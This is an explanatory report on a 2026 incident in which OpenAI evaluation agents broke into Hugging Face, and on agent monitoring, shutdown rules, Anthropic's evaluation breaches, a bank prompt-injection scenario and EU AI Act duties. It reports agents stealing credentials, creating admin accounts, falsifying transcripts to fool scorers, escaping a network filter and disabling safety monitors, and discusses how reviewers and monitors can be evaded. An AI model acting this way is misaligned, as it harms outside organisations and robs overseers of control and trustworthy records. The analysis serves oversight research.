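The alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and nobody initially connected it with Hugging Face. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI's summary dates its first containment measures to 20 July, when responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and blocked the evaluation completely. Staff made the connection to Hugging Face that day because the company had already replaced two of the credentials they found.

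*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had stopped on 13 July, because a later attack on its systems triggered the alert. Hugging Face might then have connected the breach to OpenAI, since it had found the address of OpenAI's package service in its investigation.

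Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. For May and June, "failed to act" is the more accurate description. On 27 June, staff already had a correct alarm and a correct explanation of its source, so a more accurate detector would have made little difference. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Whether that response would have prevented the breach is uncertain, because the July repair kept the agents off the internet for less than three days.

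### Would auto-review have stopped the agents?

After the incident, OpenAI ran auto-review on some of the recorded runs. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

In OpenAI's product, a denial by the reviewer normally blocks one action, and the agent can try something else. Hundreds of persistent agents would have had many chances to find an action that the reviewer missed, and they were sharing what worked. The reviewer would be strong protection if each flag ended the run. For example, if it flagged each dangerous action with a probability of 60% and its errors were independent, the chance that it would flag at least one of ten dangerous actions would be 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or about 99.99%.

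A replay also cannot show how the agents would have reacted to a reviewer, because the recorded agents had no reviewer to avoid. After the first denial, a real run would have diverged from the recording. The agent might have given up or put its remaining effort into getting past the reviewer.

OpenAI does not report how many runs it tested, how it chose them or how often the reviewer flagged legitimate actions. False alarms are a particular problem here because the assigned task was itself an attack. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe, but many of those answers are what the test requires, so flagging them does not show that a safeguard can tell an assigned attack from a break-in at another company. Auto-review may do better because it takes into account what the user wanted, but this would need to be tested on runs in which agents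 attacked only their assigned targets.

In a separate experiment, OpenAI measured how often agents tried to compromise systems outside their task. With the software and instructions from its Codex product, the rate could be less than 1% of that with the simpler instructions used in research. This is evidence that instructions can prevent some of the behaviour, but the experiment did not test monitoring. Wijk and colleagues note that even OpenAI's researchers could not use the main research model after the incident, so the experiment may have used other models.

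### Would the newer reasoning monitor have given a day's warning?

In the monitoring section of its technical report, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the chain-of-thought monitor it had deployed by August would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Monitoring could plausibly have caught the agents before the breach, since they were online for three days beforehand and their reasoning was unusually open. OpenAI found that the models were explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the agents seemed unconcerned that anyone might read their reasoning. A monitor reading the same text would have had strong evidence. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may reveal less in their reasoning.

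But OpenAI published no results with the claim, such as how many runs the monitor flagged or when it raised the first alert. The company also says it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the same work improved the deployed monitor, the replay tested the monitor partly on cases used to improve it, and monitors can do much worse on new cases than on those.

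Replaying only the incident also leaves out the false alarms that staff would have received in other weeks. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Suppose there were 20,000, including the 1,200 on the message board, and the monitor had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It would have flagged 1,080 of the agents on the board and 188 others, so about 85% of its alarms would have been correct. In a similar experiment with no misbehaviour, it would have raised 200 false alarms. Staff who had just dismissed those 200 might well have dismissed a real alarm too.

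Paging staff earlier would have prevented the breach only if somebody had then stopped the run. After an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff let the run continue. The replay therefore supports the claim that OpenAI could have detected the agents sooner, but does not show whether staff would have stopped the run.

Another problem is that the transcripts may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small tests aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people, and the preparations remained visible in the transcripts. But OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different runs. Either way, monitoring agents this capable requires comparing the transcript with a record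 the agent can't alter.

Wijk and colleagues could not settle these questions. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs from their review, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts.

### What outside reviewers found in the monitoring system

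The separate review by METR and Redwood Research did examine the monitoring. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation studied the monitoring system as it stood when OpenAI discovered the intrusion. They had access to OpenAI's code, its monitor prompts and about a dozen of its staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that the reviewers estimated only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI's March figure of 99.9% is not directly comparable because it covered only internal coding traffic. The reviewers also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring or switch it off. Extending the existing monitor to the cyber evaluations might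 not have been enough, because the agents in those evaluations were skilled at finding such weaknesses.

The reviewers have not verified OpenAI's fixes, and the public has only a broad summary of their 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the reviewers could not independently disclose those redactions.

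### OpenAI's new rules for stopping a run

In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring the chain of thought in every workload where a model can use tools. It had already extended this monitoring to training and evaluations of its frontier models. Campus Technology describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass worrying cases to more expensive automated investigators.

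The most important change for a case like 27 June is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish that an alarm is false within 30 minutes of being notified. In June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour.

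A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July. On 19 July, the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. At Hugging Face, about eleven and a half hours passed between the first extraction of private data and the first command that agents ran on its servers. A more direct attack could leave much less time to respond.

OpenAI also planned several changes to escalation and response:

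- Severity levels would specify which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents.
- A protocol would name the teams that must take part and the people who can decide to pause or resume work.
- New tools would let responders halt every evaluation of a given type across the company.
- Software would end an evaluation automatically if the people paged did not respond.

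These plans address the failures in May and June more directly than a better detector would. They still depend on the shutdown working.

### The September escape and the end of the pause

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model got past the network filter of a restricted training environment. In this training incident, OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

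Visibility and detection had improved greatly since July, when the agents were online for days without an alarm, but this time the response failed. A company that plants test cases to measure a monitor's recall should therefore sometimes continue the test until the run has stopped, because a test that ends with the alarm would not have revealed this fault.

OpenAI responded in September by pausing training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links a separate, earlier pause, announced in August, to the Hugging Face intrusion.

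OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing models. OpenAI also had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take more effort, and the agents in July worked for days.

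Two news reports from October suggest that the problem extends beyond a single evaluation. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that two internal coding agents disabled or weakened monitoring after training resumed.

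### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 past evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. An outside partner ran the test environment and had mistakenly left internet access open, so the models did not have to break out of it. As in OpenAI's tests, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

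The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) largely supports this criticism. The company says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample as small as the 0.2% mentioned earlier would probably have missed all three incidents.

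Anthropic's failure came at an earlier stage than OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff received warnings and misjudged them or did not pass them on, whereas Anthropic describes no warning before its review. Anthropic reports that the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected the activity either.

The company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. Both have resumed with a new classifier or similar monitoring. When Anthropic's classifier detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic blocking is faster than paging someone who has up to 30 minutes to decide. It is also easier to justify in a test than in a product, because a false alarm stops one test run rather than a customer's work.

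Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to block internet access by default, confirm that every task is solvable, and tell the model what it must not do. Partners must also monitor each run continuously and end it if the model exceeds its permitted scope. Confirming that tasks are solvable addresses one of the conditions behind the Hugging Face attack.

Training needs a different version of the classifier, because a model that loses reward whenever it is flagged may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to prevent this, but does not explain how. It paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and most training had resumed by the end of August. In September, Anthropic cautioned that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

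Anthropic had also misinterpreted monitoring results, much as OpenAI did on 27 June. Its automated monitors flagged some training environments as flawed, for example because a model could cheat in them, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

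## Who is responsible for monitoring an agent?

In Anthropic's evaluation incidents, an outside partner ran the test environment and Anthropic kept the transcripts. Agents in ordinary business use can depend on more companies, each of which holds different records and can stop different actions. The company using the agent is usually best placed to judge whether an action was legitimate, but it often needs other companies' records to do so.

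### A bank, a rented model and a credit bureau

Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. Suppose the bank builds such an agent on a model it rents from a developer. The agent gets credit histories from a credit bureau's tool server, and its harness runs on a cloud company's machines.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | What it usually can't see |
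|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text going into and out of the model, for this bank and other customers | The model's responses, or the bank's whole account | Whether a tool call took effect, or whether the client had agreed to it |
| Bank | Harness logs, client files and final decisions | Any tool call that passes through the harness, or the whole run | Hidden reasoning, the bureau's systems and attacks on other banks |
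| Credit bureau | Each lookup made with the bank's credentials | One lookup or all of them | Why the agent wanted the information |
| Cloud host | Machines, storage and network connections | A machine or its network access | The task, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |

Suppose an applicant uploads a document with hidden text that tells the agent to look up 20 other people and put their credit histories in the applicant's file. The bureau receives 20 valid requests from a bank that sends thousands a day. The cloud host sees encrypted traffic to an approved address. The developer's model processes the hidden text, but the developer doesn't know who has applied for an account. The bank does, but it can't tell whom the agent looked up if its harness logged only that the tool ran. Comparing the bank's list of applicants with the bureau's list of lookups would reveal 20 people who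 never applied, and would require only names and times, not conversations.

Other attacks can be detected only by comparing activity across customers. If 40 banks each investigate only after 20 similar attempts in a week, an attacker can try the same hidden text five times a week at every bank without triggering an investigation. The developer processes all 200 attempts, but can connect them only if it keeps some record of them.

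Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer may have to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. If the agent tended to reject applicants from one district, the pattern would show up in the bank's decisions over several months, but the cause might be an error in the bureau's data. The developer and the cloud host have little evidence of either the pattern or its cause.

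The bank also has the most precise controls. It can block one lookup and let the rest of the work continue, whereas the developer might have to suspend the account and halt all onboarding. It therefore makes sense for the bank to be mainly responsible for day-to-day monitoring, with contracts that require the other companies to supply particular records and act on urgent requests.

Such arrangements are immature. Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers for their NIST publication and drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories, and no company in the example could cover all six alone: whether a system works as intended, whether it stays available, how well it serves its users, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society.

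Workshop participants asked what information companies should pass up and down the supply chain, and when. Some did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the customers monitor that use and report it, and privacy commitments to business customers can prevent sharing. Rao and colleagues document these gaps but don't assign responsibility, and they list "Who Monitors?" as an open question.

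NIST also has projects specifically about agents. In early 2026 it asked for public comments on agent security, started an initiative on agent standards, and proposed a project on how agents identify themselves and receive permissions. In the bank's case, reliable identification would let the bureau tell the agent's lookups from those of the bank's employees.

### Sending an alert without the conversation

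In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses that used its Fable 5 model to let it keep their conversations for 30 days. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use the model as a result. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests on it because the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this rule with OpenAI's plan to detect misuse without keeping customers' data.

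OpenAI already offers some business customers "zero data retention", under which it does not keep prompts or responses after processing them. Its existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. For the bank, it would work like this:

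1. The bank stores the agent's conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that its staff don't have.
2. Automated software examines related interactions together.
3. If the software detects a risk, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to take action against the account. The bank can investigate using its own records, and can share some of them if it wants to appeal.

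OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. It keeps them for manual review because the law requires it to report such material.

OpenAI began the rollout in September, but by late November only a small group of companies had access, with no date for a wider release. By then Anthropic had opened a beta of its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the 30-day requirement but lets customers store the data themselves.

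Much of OpenAI's description remains unverified. Software has to decrypt conversations to read them, and when OpenAI previewed the system, it had not explained how the software would do this without giving the company access. It had promised a technical paper for September. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria it uses to decide what is unsafe.

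One possible method is confidential computing, in which software processes data inside a part of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot inspect. The hardware can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, a process called remote attestation. The bank would release its decryption key only if the fingerprint matched that of a version it had approved. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. OpenAI is testing confidential computing in a related product, Private Inference, which isolates customers' data while the model runs.

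Attestation can show which software ran, but not how much misuse that software misses. It also makes updates harder, as Tetali acknowledges. Each new version has a new fingerprint, so if a developer updated its detector every day, the bank would have to either approve a version every day or trust someone else to do so.

It is also unclear whether the system could detect the attack on 40 banks. OpenAI mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts, but does not say whether its software can combine data from different customers. If the software examines each bank's data separately and five attempts are too few to trigger an alert, OpenAI receives no signals to combine.

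False alarms are another problem, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle them. Suppose the software issues 50 severe alerts about cyberattacks, of which five are real and 45 come from authorised security tests. OpenAI can't tell which are real from the category and severity alone. Suspending all 50 accounts would cut off 45 legitimate customers, while waiting for explanations would give the five attackers more time.

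An honest bank has good reason to investigate an alert and share evidence, but a customer who is carrying out the attack also controls the evidence and can withhold it or invent an explanation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia considers the design feasible but difficult to verify, and argues that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

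The arrangement also covers only part of the bank's agent. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* cites a warning in OpenAI's documentation that data sent to third-party services, including MCP servers, falls under those services' own policies. The credit bureau could therefore keep a record of every lookup even if OpenAI kept nothing.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own agent can be both provider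 and deployer. If the bank bought a finished agent from a software company, that company would normally be the provider.

The credit bureau and the cloud host are neither providers nor deployers. However, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, so the bank could use it to obtain the bureau's lookup records.

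The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. An agent that only answers questions about opening hours would not be. The main monitoring duties are:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of a high-risk system | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring its operation |
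| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor its use, keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months, suspend use if it may pose a serious risk, and report serious incidents |
| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Collect and analyse data about its performance throughout its lifetime |
| 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, with shorter limits for deaths and some other cases |
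| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay |

Article 26 lets banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. Article 12 leaves the contents of the logs largely open, so one compliant bank's logs might be much more useful to an investigator than another's.

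A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The leak of 20 credit histories could qualify as a breach of those obligations. An attempted leak that the harness blocked probably would not, even though it might be an important warning for other banks.

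The 2026 amendments, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the high-risk requirements. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, the bank's duties to monitor its credit agent therefore come mainly from other law, such as banking and data protection rules.

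The duties in Article 55 follow a separate schedule. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers starts a year later. The duties cover only the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The model developer may therefore have incident-reporting duties now, while the bank's high-risk duties are more than a year away. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

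### Models used only inside their developer

The Next Web argues that Article 55 may not cover the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never placed that model on the market. If this is right, a developer could have no duty under Article 55 to report an incident caused by its most capable model.

The Act's text gives this argument considerable support. Article 2 applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them for distribution or use in a commercial activity. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In Osborne Clarke's text, the definition of "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, applies to AI systems but not to models.

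Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts a developer's own model from the rules for models when the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal coding agent that writes much of a company's commercial software might not qualify for this exemption. The recital also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital can only help interpret the Act's articles, not override them, so it is doubtful that this statement could extend the obligations to a model that Article 2 excludes.

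Whether Article 55 applies may also depend on what counts as a separate model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life cycle, so the Commission could argue that Article 55 covers an internal model that is a further-trained version of one already on sale. The Next Web's argument is much stronger if the internal model came from a new training run and nobody outside the company has used it.

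Even if Article 55 applied, the developer would have to report only serious incidents. The agents took four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and a lawyer could dispute whether that was serious harm to property. The claim is therefore probably correct for a research model that its developer uses only internally, but it shouldn't be extended to every internal use of a model.

The rules for AI systems do not fill this gap. A developer that uses an internal coding agent in its European offices may have put an AI system into service, but a coding agent is not normally high-risk, so Articles 12, 26, 72 and 73 would not apply.

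California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers internal models more directly. It requires large developers of frontier models to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must also report certain safety incidents, generally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers can report such deception only if they detect it, so the rule's value depends heavily on their monitoring.

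Other states have used their investigative powers. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena after the Hugging Face intrusion, and that 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents. These demands can help establish what happened, but they come after the harm and can't recover records that nobody kept.

### Should outsiders have access to agents' records?

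Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. According to The Next Web, he had been asking for this for weeks when OpenAI published its technical report on the intrusion. Victims of an intrusion have reason to want these traces, because their own logs may show what an intruder did but not who sent it or why.

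The best argument for outside access is that developers' accounts of their own monitoring can be wrong or incomplete. For example, outside reviewers found that OpenAI may have been monitoring less of its internal coding traffic than it had announced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now monitors every internal deployment in which models use tools, but outsiders cannot confirm this without similar access to its systems. Access would also let researchers compare different companies' monitors on the same trajectories, which would be fairer than comparing published alert rates.

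Privacy is a serious objection, and removing names does not fully answer it. Rao and colleagues cite research warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify a user. If a bank's trace records an application for an unusually large mortgage in a small village, a neighbour may recognise the applicant. Stored records can also be subject to legal demands. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it did not have their data.

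Publishing traces could also help attackers. The traces from the Hugging Face intrusion contain working attacks and may contain credentials, and other traces could reveal which actions a monitor tends to miss. Developers could remove the most dangerous parts, but they would then decide what the public learns about their own failures. A shared archive of many companies' traces would also attract attackers.

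The cost of outside review depends on how much the inspectors examine. If an inspector spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 randomly chosen runs, the review takes about 167 hours. Finding no unsafe runs would put the unsafe rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, assuming that the inspector would recognise any unsafe run. A large developer could afford this review, but a sample of 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss a theft that occurs once in 100,000 runs. Inspectors would need to choose risky runs as well as random ones, and plant some unsafe cases to test the monitor. Rao and colleagues list administrative burden and the difficulty of hiring qualified experts among the barriers to monitoring. Both would be greater problems for a small bank than for OpenAI.

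These objections are much stronger against publishing every trace than against confidential inspection. An inspector could read records on the company's premises, take no copies, and publish only findings and error rates. This would be an independent check only if the inspector chose which records to examine and could freely report unfavourable results. METR and Redwood Research had valuable access to OpenAI, but OpenAI could redact their public summary.

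Inspection also depends on how long companies keep their records. The earliest of Anthropic's evaluation incidents went unnoticed for about three months. If a bank took that long to discover a theft, the evidence would be gone from a 30-day store of conversations, but it would still be in logs kept for six months, as the AI Act will require.
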